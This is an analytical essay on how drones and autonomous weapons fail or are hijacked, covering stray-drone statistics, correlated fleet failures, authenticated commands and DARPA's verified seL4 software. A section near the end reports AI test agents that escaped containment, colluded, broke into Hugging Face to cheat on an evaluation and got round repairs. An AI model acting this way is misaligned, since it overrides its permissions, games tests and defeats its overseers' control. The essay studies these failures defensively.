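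Drones also strayed into Latvia, Lithuania and Finland, which have not published comparable totals. The incidents named earlier add roughly 15 drones to Estonia's 39. If those three countries together had about one and a half times as many strays as Estonia, most of them unreported, the total would be around 100. A range of 40 to 100 strays gives:

40 ÷ 10,000 = 0.4%, and 100 ÷ 2,000 = 5%

The middle of the range is more likely than the ends. About 55 strays among 5,000 drones would be 1.1%.

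Single nights give similar results. On September 1, one drone entered Estonia while Russian forces reportedly intercepted 38 over the Leningrad region, according to Myronyshena (2026, *Estonia, Romania report drone incursions amid Russian and Ukrainian aerial attacks*). On November 11, Sytas and Golubkova reported that at least four drones strayed into Baltic airspace, compared with the 151 that Drozdenko claimed. These figures put the share that strayed at about 2.6% on both nights, counting the strays in the total. Both nights were included because drones strayed, so adding nights when every drone stayed over Russia would lower the average.

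The count of stray drones could be too low or too high. Estonian radars detect objects below 100 metres only intermittently, and in August searchers found wreckage near the village of Aakre without knowing when the drone had arrived. Adding national counts together can also count the same drone more than once. One of the three drones that entered Latvia on the night of November 11 came from Lithuania and flew on towards Estonia, according to the Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Naktī uz 11. novembri Latvijas gaisa telpā ielidojuši trīs bezpilota lidaparāti*. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *At least 24 drone incidents recorded in Baltic states* (2026), which counted 15 incidents this year up to May 21, includes both Russian and Ukrainian drones and notes that officials did not always specify how many had crossed.

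The number launched is even less certain. Counts of drones shot down omit those that reached their targets, and governors have reasons to inflate the counts. Even reports of the same speech give different figures. TASS quoted Drozdenko's first-quarter figure as 343, while Meduza's *Russia’s Leningrad Region shot down 243 Ukrainian drones* (2026), citing a local news site, gives 243. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung wrote of "hundreds" of drones launched towards north-western Russia, but Herem later spoke of thousands.

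The rate of straying also differs from the rate of redirection, because drones can stray for other reasons. Herem lists electronic warfare as a possible cause, along with human or technical errors in setting the drones' routes and damage from Russian air defences. He had no confirmed explanation for the drone that reached southern Estonia on November 11 after crossing Lithuania and Latvia. If half the strays had nothing to do with false signals, redirection into NATO countries would be half as common as straying. However, the count leaves out drones that false signals send elsewhere, such as into a Russian forest, so redirection of every kind could be several times more common than these figures suggest.

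### What zero cases can establish

Nobody has confirmed an enemy takeover of a weapon in war, but the risk could still be above zero. Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how high such a risk could be. If an event has not happened in *n* independent trials, the upper bound on its probability, at 95% confidence, is about 3/*n*.

If the event has probability *p* in each trial, the chance that it never happens in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The rule's upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. When *p* is small, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, *np* is about 3 at the upper bound, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

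Suppose an army flies 10,000 drone sorties and no enemy takes over a drone. The upper bound on the takeover rate is then 3 ÷ 10,000, or 0.03% per sortie, because at any higher rate there would have been less than a 5% chance of seeing no takeovers. The true rate could be far lower.

This assumes that everyone would hear about a takeover. If only one in 20 would become public, 0.03% is the upper bound on public takeovers, and the bound on all takeovers is 20 times as high:

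20 × 0.03% = 0.6%

At that rate there would be 60 takeovers in 10,000 sorties. About three would normally become public, with a 5% chance that none would. The number of sorties and the share of takeovers made public are both illustrative. With a million sorties and the same secrecy, the upper bound on the takeover rate would fall to 0.006%, but if only one takeover in 2,000 became public, it would return to 0.6%. More sorties reduce the uncertainty only if we have some idea what share of takeovers stay secret.

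The result also depends on rejecting every disputed case. If one takeover in the 10,000 sorties was real, the upper bound would rise from 3/*n* (0.03%) to about 4.7/*n* (0.047%). That change is modest, so the disputed status of Khmeimim and Kashmir affects the bound less than the guess about secrecy does.

The rule of three gives a much higher upper limit when there are few trials. Nobody seems to have been hurt by the roughly 55 known Baltic strays, and Naharnet's *Europe faces stray Ukrainian drones as Kyiv targets Russian oil exports* noted after the fall of Latvia's government that there had been no recent deaths or injuries. But 3 ÷ 55 is about 5%, so the record doesn't rule out an injury or death in one of every 20 strays.

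The weakest assumption is that the sorties are independent. That is reasonable for a pilot's mistake or a worn part, which affects only one drone, but not for an attack on something that many drones share. Suppose all 10,000 sorties used one type of drone, whose maker issued 20 versions of its software during that time. An enemy who secretly alters one version could take over every drone that runs it. For this kind of attack, there have been only 20 trials rather than 10,000, and 3 ÷ 20 is 15%. (The exact figure is about 14%, since the approximation is crude for so few trials.) So 10,000 safe flights are compatible with a one-in-seven chance that an enemy corrupts the next version and takes over the whole fleet. Even 20 may be too many, because a single intruder inside the manufacturer could have had access to all the versions.

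Unlike mechanical wear, an attack also happens when an enemy chooses. If the enemy is saving an ability for a bigger war, years without attacks provide almost no evidence about how many to expect on the first day of that war. Flights against an opponent who lacks the skill to attempt a takeover don't really test whether a weapon can resist one either.

### Biases in the record

Some failures are more likely to stay secret than others. When a weapon kills allied airmen, their government wants an explanation and may publish one, as Britain did after losing the Tornado. If a drone disappears over enemy territory, investigators have no wreckage to examine, and nobody outside the unit may ask what happened. The table therefore probably overrepresents fatal accidents near friendly forces and underrepresents interception, which its victims may never discover.

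Boasting, by contrast, inflates the counts for takeover and redirection. An army that says it seized control of an enemy's drones sounds more skilful than one that says it jammed them, so some of the claims in those two rows probably describe jamming or luck. Boasting also inflates claims of drones shot down, which is one reason the Baltic denominator is so rough.

Disputes about whether there was an attacker at all are harder to correct for. A country whose drone has crashed in a friendly state would rather blame the enemy than its own route planning, and the friendly state often prefers that explanation too. Latvia's armed forces blamed Russian electronic warfare for the drone of June 8 on the same day that NATO jets shot it down, according to the Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Latvijas gaisa telpā sabiedroto iznīcinātāji notrieca ārvalstu bezpilota lidaparātu*. They may have measured interference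 that night, but they could hardly have finished examining the debris. Herem's list of causes in December was more cautious, although he too saw no reason to doubt Ukraine's statement that it had not deliberately routed drones through Estonia.

Conversely, the owner of a hijacked weapon has a reason to call the attack a malfunction, since admitting it would tell the enemy what had worked. American officials blamed a malfunction for the loss of the RQ-170, and the Indian Army blamed one for a loss over Kashmir. An owner whose drone really had malfunctioned would say the same thing. Some victims may sincerely believe an attack was an accident, as Iran's engineers had reason to while Stuxnet was breaking their centrifuges. These errors move cases in both directions between the attack rows and the malfunction row, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

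Errors also enter when counts are retold. RIA Novosti, a Russian state agency, reported Herem's count in *В Эстонии назвали число украинских дронов, залетевших в страну за 12 дней* (2026) and said the 39 entries happened "in 12 days", when they happened on 12 days spread over eight months. A daily rate calculated from the Russian version would be about 20 times too high.

The most serious bias for autonomous weapons is that the table contains so few of them. The figures probably overstate how vulnerable an autonomous weapon without a link would be to radio attacks, and understate errors by trained models, because most weapons in the table didn't have them. Combining all the rows into a single failure rate for autonomous weapons would make the bias worse.

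### What may change the rates

AI may change the rates by making it easier to find flaws in software. If the number of known flaws doubled and attackers kept exploiting the same share of them, they would exploit twice as many.

Public lists of software flaws mostly cover ordinary programs and seldom include the code inside a missile. But the computers that plan missions, load target files and distribute updates often run commercial programs, so an increase in listed flaws would probably affect the supporting network before the weapon itself. That would raise the rates of interception and disabling more than the rate of takeover, which also requires knowledge of the particular weapon.

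Defenders can use the same tools, and they have a large advantage when the software is secret, because they have the code and the enemy usually doesn't. An army that scans its missile software before deployment could remove flaws before any attacker sees them. The advantage is smaller with cheap drones, since each side can study hundreds of captured ones. Finding a flaw also helps only if someone repairs it. The American weapons programme had corrected only one of 20 known weaknesses when the testers returned, so a list of 200 would not have made it much safer. My guess is that AI favours defenders who can update their weapons within days and otherwise favours attackers, but there is no published count of attacks on weapons to test this against.

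Autonomy will probably change the kinds of failure that are common more than the total number. A drone without a command link still depends on its navigation, its supporting network and its trained model, so failures should shift towards those. Model errors may be harder to count, because a missed or mistaken target leaves less obvious evidence than a lost signal.

Fleets are also growing so fast that failures could become more numerous even if the rate of each kind fell. Ukraine's industry can make more than 8 million small piloted attack drones a year, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026). If each flew once, a takeover rate of 0.03%, the upper bound from 10,000 sorties, would mean 2,400 takeovers a year. That many would be hard to hide, which is some reason to think the true rate for such drones is well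 below that bound.

### What expert surveys measure

Where records are poor, researchers sometimes ask experts instead. In the largest recent attempt for AI risks, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds, read each other's reasons and may revise their answers. The experts rated 24 kinds of risk for the five years to late 2030, with each expert rating only those within their own expertise.

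On average, they gave "weapons and cyberattacks" a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe if governments and companies continued as they were, with a 95% confidence interval of 15% to 27.5%. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. With practical and affordable safeguards, the figure fell to 12%. About 27% of all the experts included this risk among the three that worried them most, more than chose any other.

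None of this shows how often autonomous weapons fail, or why. The category covers deliberate use of AI to do harm, including writing malware, designing biological weapons and deploying autonomous weapons. It therefore includes an autonomous weapon that kills exactly the people its owner intended to kill. A hijacked weapon might also belong in this category, or in the separate one for security weaknesses in AI systems, and the experts did not estimate hijacking separately.

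Comparing categories does not help much either, because the figure for misalignment, about 17%, or 9% with safeguards, covers AI systems of every kind. The 21% and 17% figures therefore do not show that enemies and misaligned models are about equally likely to make a weapon attack the wrong people. Saeri and colleagues describe their percentages as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies. They also note that participants in forecasting tournaments gave far lower figures, from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, using much stricter definitions of catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths.

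A survey that addressed the question would describe a particular weapon, enemy and number of sorties to experts, and ask them how many sorties would end in each outcome in the table. It would be most useful if some of the experts had read classified accident reports, since the others would be estimating from much the same short list of public cases.

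## How attacks and design failures differ

An attack and a design failure can both make a missile hit the same building, but they differ in when they happen, how they spread through a fleet and what it takes to prevent another. Here, "design failure" means any failure not caused by an enemy, whether malfunction, specification failure or misalignment.

### Six points of comparison

An attacker can choose when to strike, whereas a design failure happens when particular conditions trigger it. The attackers who erased Viasat's modems struck about an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine. The Patriot's clock error at Dhahran depended only on how long the computer had been running. The difference is smaller in practice because the long hours, broken communications and unfamiliar targets of war expose weak designs. Scharre said in a late-2025 interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours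 that armies should expect their systems to do worse in war than in peacetime tests.

Attacks and design flaws can both affect many weapons, but an attack is easier to synchronise. Thousands of Hezbollah's pagers exploded at the same moment, whereas the clock error in the Patriot missile system did harm only where a crew had left the computer on for days. When failures are staggered, an army can learn from the first one and ground or repair the other weapons.

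Testing is better at finding design failures, but this only helps if somebody acts on the results. Scharre notes that Patriot missile systems had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training before they did so in Iraq. Testing is much less likely to find a planted backdoor, or misaligned aims in a model that can recognise a test.

An attacker usually has a reason to hide, as Stuxnet's makers did when they fed normal readings to the operators at Natanz. Nobody hides a design failure that shoots down an allied jet, so it comes to light almost at once. A flaw that does no visible harm can last much longer. Vignard cites Heartbleed, an accidental error in widely used encryption software that went unreported for nearly two and a half years, and an estimate that such flaws last 10 months on average before they are found and fixed. Until a flaw is fixed, any enemy who finds it can use it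 to attack the system.

Investigators can often reproduce a design failure, because the faulty rule is still in the program. The British inquiry could therefore trace the loss of the Tornado partly to the Patriot's broad criteria. After an attack, the intruder may have deleted the evidence. The cause of the Indian drone's flight over the Kashmir line is still in dispute. Trained models are harder to investigate even without an intruder. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to search a model's training data for similar incidents and test how removing parts of the data changes its behaviour. An army that bought its model from a company might be unable to do either.

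Repairs last longest when nobody is trying to defeat them. Between 1915 and 1963, the US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat. It then introduced a strict safety programme, and over the next 40 years it lost only one more, which the programme had not certified. In contrast, Russian engineers responded to Kyiv's jammers by fitting Shahed drones with antennas that resist jamming better.

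### One fault in a thousand weapons

Suppose an army sends 1,000 weapons on an operation, and each has a 0.1% chance of failing in a way that makes it attack the wrong target. On average, one will fail:

1,000 × 0.001 = 1

This average is the same whether the weapons fail separately or together, but the risk of a disaster is not. If the failures are independent, the probability of exactly *k* failures is:

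P(*k*) = C(1000, *k*) × 0.001ᵏ × 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

C(1000, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* weapons out of 1,000. The probabilities for every *k* from 10 upwards add up to about one in ten million. Suppose instead that the weapons fail only through one shared cause, which has a 0.1% chance of occurring and makes all of them fail.

| | Independent failures | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 1 | 1 |
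| Chance of no failures | 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance of ten or more | About 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail | Effectively zero | 1 in 1,000 |

A fleet whose weapons share one cause of failure is more dangerous than one whose weapons fail independently, but it looks safer. After 100 operations, an army with the first kind of fleet has a 90% chance of having seen no failures, while an army with the second will have seen about 100 and had plenty of chances to correct them.

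Real fleets fall somewhere in between, but even a small shared risk matters. If 5% of each weapon's risk came from a shared cause, the chance of losing control of the whole fleet would be 0.005%, or one in 20,000. That is several hundred times the chance of ten or more weapons failing independently.

Weapons that run the same software can fail together, whether through an attack or a design failure. Identical programs give the same wrong answer to the same input, and an intruder who has found a way into one copy can probably use it on the others. Scharre argues that thousands of soldiers, by contrast, are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake, and that a soldier who hears an order to attack friendly forces might dismiss it as a clumsy enemy trick. He slightly overstates how much people differ, because they can also share training and information, as the Patriot crews who mistook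 White's jet for a missile did.

Extra backups add less protection if one event can disable them all. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, a single tsunami disabled 12 of the 13 backup generators.

An attacker can make a shared failure worse by choosing when it happens. Suppose an accidental shared fault has a 0.1% chance of occurring in a given year, and that the year includes a five-day crisis. If every day is equally likely, the chance that the fault occurs during the crisis is:

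0.1% × 5/365 ≈ 0.0014%, or about one in 73,000

Suppose instead that 0.1% is the chance that an enemy has gained access to the fleet and is waiting for the crisis to use it. The risk during those five days is then the full 0.1%, which is 73 times as high. The real gap is probably smaller, because an army uses its weapons more in a crisis, which makes accidents more likely.

The 0.1% is the hardest number to estimate. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, estimates within NASA of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from one in 100 among working engineers to one in 100,000 among managers, even though the engineers had physical parts to examine. The chance of an attack is harder to estimate because it also depends on what an enemy decides to do.

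### Which danger deserves priority

Scharre treats hacking, enemy manipulation and plain software errors as causes of the same danger, "mass fratricide", in which large numbers of weapons turn on their own side. The cause matters little at first to troops under fire from their own drones, and a person who can halt the attack may help whatever the cause. His *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), written ten years later for the same Washington think tank, CNAS, adds AI systems that secretly work against their users, which he calls a new kind of insider threat. He also thinks the loss of trust after an accident can be more damaging than the accident. After the second Patriot shootdown in 2003, the US military effectively took the system offline for the rest of the invasion.

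Grouping dangers by their result has a drawback, because the dangers need different remedies. Authenticated commands do not fix a badly written target rule, and realistic exercises do little to stop someone with a stolen key. A human supervisor is also less useful against an intruder, who may cut the communication link or falsify what the supervisor sees. Scharre partly accepts this, since he warns that one hack could both start wrong attacks and lock out the people trying to stop them.

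Security researchers tend to worry first that attackers will compromise a weapon. Olejnik, in *The Risk of Cyberattacks on Weapons Systems*, argues that weapons "almost certainly contain vulnerabilities" because they run on software much like any other. He cites a 2021 Pentagon briefing that disclosed security risks in a guided missile, a missile warning system and the B-2 bomber. He also cites a Defense Science Board report of possible but unconfirmed attempts to insert malicious parts into critical weapons. The best reason for putting attacks first is that an enemy looks for the flaw that will do the most harm, whereas accidents happen without regard to how much harm they cause.

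Olejnik acknowledges that a takeover would be "far from simple", because the attacker needs access as well as a flaw, and many weapons have few connections and use unusual technology. No wartime takeover has been publicly confirmed. His essay does not compare compromise with accidents, so it supports taking compromise seriously more than it supports ranking it first among the risks.

Many alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend, expect learned aims to matter more as systems become more capable. A strong system with the wrong aim may pursue it competently and get around obstacles, whereas a weak one makes clumsy mistakes. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published after the company's own test agents broke into another firm's systems, offers some support for this. It reports that most of the cheating OpenAI sees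 consists of simple shortcuts, such as looking up answers, but that the methods have become more complex as its models have improved.

The main objection is that most weapons with trained models use them only to recognise targets, and such a model cannot plan. Armies can also choose not to put a general-purpose agent in charge of weapons. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that armed forces would probably have to be much more automated than they are now for an AI system to seize political power. He did not dismiss the risk, and complained that officials in Washington treat the idea of an AI agent escaping from a laboratory as something from a film, as they did drone swarms 15 years earlier.

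Others see more danger in ordinary error and in what people knowingly decide. *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones* (2026), an essay by Rebecca Gordon, describes Lavender, an Israeli program that rated how likely people in Gaza were to be militants. According to +972 Magazine, the Israeli army approved it for choosing targets even though a check of a random sample had found a 10% error rate. The program eventually listed more than 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them wrongly if the same rate held for the whole list. The army has denied using AI to identify militants. If the magazine is right, the army knew about the errors and accepted them, and no enemy had tampered with the program.

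This view fits the known deaths best, but they are poor evidence about rare failures that affect a whole fleet at once. Human decisions and automation can also make each other worse. Scharre says in the interview that some dictatorships have fallen because soldiers refused to fire on protesters. A leader who wants to harm civilians has fewer people to persuade if the weapons are autonomous.

For the weapons in use today, human decisions and ordinary error deserve the most attention. An army deciding how many identical weapons to rely on at once has more reason to follow Scharre and plan for both hacking and accidents. Misaligned goals would become a much larger concern if armies handed planning to general-purpose agents.

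### When the intruder is an AI system

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had told them to. The incident was both an attack on Hugging Face and a failure of OpenAI's own system.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described an intrusion carried out entirely by an autonomous AI system. The company had contained the intrusion and found no sign of tampering with its public models. It did not know which AI model was responsible, referred to an "attacker" and reported the incident to law enforcement. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents behind the intrusion were its own.

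The agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. OpenAI was measuring how well the models could hack, and to see their full ability it had switched off some of the safeguards used in its public products. It had also tried to keep the agents off the internet, but they got out and went into Hugging Face's systems looking for information that would help them cheat on the test. Some agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that this was probably unauthorised, so the problem was not simply that they had misunderstood the task.

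OpenAI blames the break-in on a combination of causes: the research model had learned to cheat during training, its agents rarely gave up, and they influenced one another after finding a way to communicate. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from those 198. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents made contact, about 700 joined the break-in, and over 90% of the agents active at its height took part. This pattern is much closer to a common-cause failure than to hundreds of independent failures.

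The agents also got around repairs as a human opponent might. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff closed the known gaps on July 5 and 6 and restarted the tests on July 7. By the next day, agents had found another way onto the internet. One team had already noticed some of the behaviour in late May. An alert on June 27 led to an investigation, but the staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop. OpenAI did not connect the activity to Hugging Face until July 20.

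In other respects the incident looked more like a design failure. The agents did not time the break-in to do the most damage. OpenAI could also read their reasoning afterwards, which investigators can seldom do with an enemy.

OpenAI calls the incident both a "warning shot" and an "outlier scenario". In a later experiment, the software and instructions from its public products reduced the models' tendency to break into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. The company had an interest in reassuring its customers, but the result suggests that the missing safeguards mattered. However, CNAS (2026) reports that in the same summer Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also disclosed that agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity tests.

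Gordon goes straight from this break-in to armed AI agents escaping their armies' control, which she says is already happening in Ukraine. Her example is the drone at the Zaporizhzhia gas station, but it apparently attacked the site its programmers had chosen, so it had not escaped anyone's control. Unlike a model that only recognises targets, OpenAI's agents had a task that called for hacking, a computer to do it with and a long time to work.

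The incident is more relevant to the computers that support weapons. An army or supplier might use similar agents to test a weapons network or maintain its software. Those agents would start inside the network, so defences meant to keep enemies out would not stop them. The incident gives no evidence that such agents would try to fire a weapon, but they could do damage while pursuing something else. On July 4, OpenAI's agents disabled one of the company's internal services, which was not their goal. A similar outage on a mission-planning server could ground a fleet.

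### Mistaking one for the other

Hugging Face mistook another company's laboratory accident for a criminal attack, and the mistake did little harm. A government that made the same mistake about its missile network might retaliate. Olejnik warns that states could treat any interference with their weapons as interference in their internal affairs. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Scharre worries that when a machine does something surprising, the other side may be unable to tell whether anyone intended it.

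A crisis makes the wrong conclusion more likely even if the evidence stays the same. Suppose, for illustration, that in quiet times one unexplained strike in 20 is an attack, so the odds are 1 to 19. If the evidence from a new strike is four times as likely after an attack as after an accident, the odds rise to 4 to 19, or a 17% chance that it was an attack. In a crisis, officials might start out thinking that attack and accident are equally likely. The same evidence would then give odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance.

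On September 26, 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov thought a real first strike would involve far more than five, so he reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflected from clouds had caused the false alarm. Soviet leaders had a hotline to Washington, but as Scharre points out, they could have learned nothing from an American denial, because the United States would have denied a real attack too.

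A government whose autonomous weapon has malfunctioned would face the same difficulty. When Ukrainian drones came down in Finland in March 2026, Ukraine's apology was believable partly because Ukraine had no reason to attack a country that supports it. An apology from Russia would have been much harder to believe.

Investigators can also make the opposite mistake and take an attack for an accident. On May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 10% of its value within minutes. American regulators first blamed a large automated sale that had set off other trading programs. Five years later, the Justice Department charged a London trader with manipulating the market, and a senior official at one of the regulators said the trader's conduct had contributed to the crash. Researchers still think there were several causes. Investigators needed five years to reach this partial answer about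 a regulated market, so they may never reach one about a drone that crashed behind enemy lines.

An army that mistakes an attack for an accident may repair the wrong part and leave the intruder in its network. If it makes the opposite mistake, it may strike a country that did nothing. An enemy could also try to cause something that looks like an accident. Vignard describes a possible "flash conflict", in which two sides' automated systems respond to each other faster than people can intervene, and notes that someone could start one deliberately.

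There is some reason for optimism that accidents won't start wars. Scharre knows of no clear historical example of an accidental war, and NATO has shot down several stray drones over the Baltic states without treating any as the start of a war. But those drones flew slowly, and most came from a friendly country. Governments also had days or weeks to examine the wreckage, whereas Petrov had only minutes to judge whether a missile warning was real.

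## Authenticated command and software that contains a break-in

There is no confirmed case of an enemy taking command of a weapon in war, but American testers have done it. The usual defence is to make the weapon reject any order that does not come from its own side. Designers can also assume that an intruder will get in somewhere and limit what he can reach from there.

### How a weapon checks an order

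Before a mission, a technician loads the same secret key, a long random number, into the drone and its operator's ground station. When the operator sends an order, the ground station attaches a counter that rises by one each time. It then runs the key, the counter and the order through a published formula to produce a short code, called a tag:

tag = F(key, counter, order)

The station transmits the order, the counter and the tag, but never the key. The drone calculates the tag using its own copy of the key. If the result matches the tag the station sent, the order came from someone who has the key, and nobody altered it on the way. The drone also checks that the counter is higher than the last one it accepted. Otherwise an enemy could record a genuine order to attack and send it again an hour later. If either check fails, the drone ignores the order.

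An enemy without the key can only guess the tag. If the tag is 128 bits long, the chance that one guess is right is:

1 ÷ 2¹²⁸ ≈ 3 × 10⁻³⁹

But anyone who extracts the key from the drone can forge orders to it. Digital signatures avoid this by using two related keys. The ground station signs each order with a private key, and the drone checks the signature with a public key, which cannot be used to make signatures.

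Encryption keeps an enemy from reading a message but does not always keep him from changing it. With some methods, an altered message still decrypts, and the receiver cannot tell that it is wrong. Authentication lets the receiver detect changes, even in an unencrypted order that the enemy can read. The militants in Iraq watched Predator video that was unencrypted, so authenticating the drone's orders would not have stopped them.

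### What authentication cannot do

Authenticating orders does not protect a drone against jamming, which stops the orders from arriving. It also does not help a drone that has a false position. The drones that strayed over the Baltic states may have received false navigation signals, but nobody has suggested that they received false orders.

An authorised person who gives a harmful order has a valid key, and so does an intruder who reaches the computer that signs orders or updates. A weapon with a badly written target rule, or a model that has learned the wrong aim, will do the wrong thing in response to a genuine order. The order to bring the Patriot launchers to ready, which preceded Lieutenant White's death in 2003, came from an officer entitled to give it.

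Authentication therefore protects mainly against takeover and forged updates. Takeover is the rarest outcome in the public record, but this may be partly because many military links already use authentication, so the rarity doesn't show that authentication has little value.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

By 1960 the United States had placed many nuclear weapons with its NATO allies in Europe, formally under American guard. Members of Congress who toured the bases that year found that the guard could be one young soldier with a rifle, standing near an allied aircraft ready to take off with an American bomb. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered permissive action links for nuclear weapons in NATO. These devices prevent anyone from arming a weapon without the right code. Early versions were combination locks. Later ones were electronic, and some disabled the weapon after too many wrong attempts.

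Nuclear weapons designers call the requirement "always/never". The weapon must always work when the proper authority orders it to, and never otherwise. These two goals conflict because each added lock makes unauthorised use less likely but also adds a way for a proper order to fail, such as a late code or a broken lock.

The military services most worried that a weapon might fail to fire when ordered were slow to accept the locks. The US Navy kept them off its submarine missiles throughout the Cold War because a submarine might be out of contact when it had to fire. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force had kept the codes for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977. The Air Force has denied this.

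Two ideas from nuclear weapons carry over to drones: a captured weapon should be useless to its captors, and the people who hold the weapon need not hold the code. The practical arrangements carry over less well. A crew unlocks a nuclear weapon once, before use, whereas a drone may need to check hundreds of orders in flight. Drones are also far more numerous. The American nuclear stockpile peaked at about 31,000 weapons, each with guards and trained custodians, while Ukraine's industry can make more than 8 million small attack drones a year.

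### Keys for millions of drones

Drones that ignore their own operators are a bigger problem with authentication than the cost of the equipment. At an illustrative $2 each, chips to store keys would cost $16 million for 8 million drones. If 1% of those drones had the wrong key, 80,000 a year would be useless, over 30 times the earlier illustrative figure of 2,400 hijackings. A hijacked drone is far more dangerous than a useless one, but a commander who is short of drones may still prefer to do without authentication.

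If all drones share one secret key, an enemy who captures one drone and extracts the key can forge orders to all the others. Giving each drone its own key limits the damage to the captured drone, but every ground station then needs the key of every drone it might control. If any of 20 stations might control any of 1,000 drones, 20,000 copies of keys must be delivered and protected.

Signatures reduce the work because each drone can store just the public key of one central authority, which certifies each of the 20 stations. An enemy who takes a drone apart then finds nothing he can use to sign orders. A captured ground station is more serious because it holds a private key. The army must then send a message that sets every drone to reject that station's orders, and drones out of contact will not receive it.

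Working with allies adds another difficulty, because two countries must set up keys in advance before one's troops can take over the other's drone in flight. Each country then depends on the other to guard the keys. Troops may also fail to load them, much as the Patriot battery that shot down the British Tornado had not loaded one set of identification codes.

### DARPA's test on a quadcopter and a helicopter

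A correct key check is of little use if an intruder can get around it through another program on the same computer. DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) tried to rule this out by mathematical proof. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, describe how it began by giving professional testers six weeks with several vehicles and full access to their documents and source code. The testers found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. They took over a small quadcopter in flight and shut out its legitimate operator. This did not surprise Fisher and colleagues, who thought the manufacturer had probably cared more that somebody could always control the quadcopter than about keeping strangers out.

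The programme's larger aircraft was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein and colleagues, 2018), the testers broke into its original software in 2013 and could have crashed it or sent it anywhere they liked.

The researchers then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software and used formal verification, a computer-checked mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. They proved that the quadcopter would discard any malformed or unauthenticated message and would eventually act on any genuine order that reached it. These guarantees are close to the "never" and "always" of nuclear weapons, except that jamming can still keep an order from arriving. The testers got another six weeks with the new version and could not break in.

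The next version was harder to protect because it contained ordinary, unverified software, as most real aircraft do. The researchers put the camera's software, which ran on Linux, in one compartment and the critical programs in others. A microkernel called seL4, the small core of an operating system, kept them apart by controlling what memory and equipment every other program could use. Orders from the ground could reach the flight computer only through a component that held the keys and checked each message. Software in the camera's compartment could not read the keys or send orders of its own.

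This time DARPA gave the testers administrator access to the camera's compartment. They never broke out of it in six weeks. During one quadcopter flight they wrecked the camera program, but the aircraft kept flying normally.

In February 2017 the Little Bird flew a course near Mesa, Arizona, while malicious camera software and a virus from a maintenance worker's USB stick attacked its mission computer. Some subsystems failed, but the flight was unaffected. The organisers trusted the software enough to run the test with at least one pilot on board. Klein and colleagues mention one safety pilot, while DARPA wrote in 2025 of two test pilots.

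The result is strong evidence because the testers had succeeded against the original software and knew everything about the new version. Boeing's engineers did most of the helicopter's redesign, so an aircraft company can use the method without staffing the whole project with specialists in proof. Hackers whom DARPA invited to attack the quadcopter at the DEF CON conference in August 2021 also failed, according to Gernot Heiser (2021), who helped create seL4 and so is not a neutral source.

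### What the proofs leave out

seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code. Fisher and colleagues report that designing and writing it took two person-years and proving it correct took 11 more. At that rate, proving the F-35's 20 million lines would take 22,000 person-years. AI systems can now write long machine-checked proofs, so the cost has probably fallen a good deal, but HACMS had to concentrate on the parts that mattered most and contain the rest.

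The proofs also depend on assumptions. HACMS assumed that the hardware worked correctly and, in its main tests, that attackers never had physical access to the aircraft. These assumptions are reasonable for a radio attack on a whole fleet, but the second fails when a drone is captured. Klein and colleagues assumed strong cryptography, excluded jamming, and acknowledged that they still had only an informal argument from the proofs about individual parts to the security of the whole aircraft. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes a kind of attack that threatens aircraft protected only by the HACMS approach.

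Even a complete proof would show only that the software meets its specification. For example, a proof that the Patriot's computer applied its criteria correctly would not have prevented the Patriot from shooting down the Tornado.

On the Little Bird, the worst a hijacked camera program could do to the rest of the system was send it false data, which another component checked before using. That check can reject an impossible position. But if the camera's compartment on an autonomous weapon contains a target-recognition model that labels a bus as a tank, the error is much harder to catch, because the output may look entirely normal. Containment could keep such a weapon flying safely and protect its keys while it attacked the wrong vehicle.

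### Adoption since 2017

DARPA says that the HACMS tools have moved into parts of the US government and the defence and commercial industries. Fisher writes in *Formal Methods at Scale* that the programme's success led Congress to include in a defence act an order for the Pentagon to study such methods, which falls short of requiring their use.

There seems to be no public confirmation that any autonomous weapon in service depends on seL4, and the named examples are modest. UNSW, the Australian university whose researchers work on seL4, lists AltaCrypt, a secure communication device that several defence forces have deployed. Collins Aerospace (2025) reported an initial integration of seL4 under a later DARPA programme, in a presentation that also covered its mission software for air vehicles.

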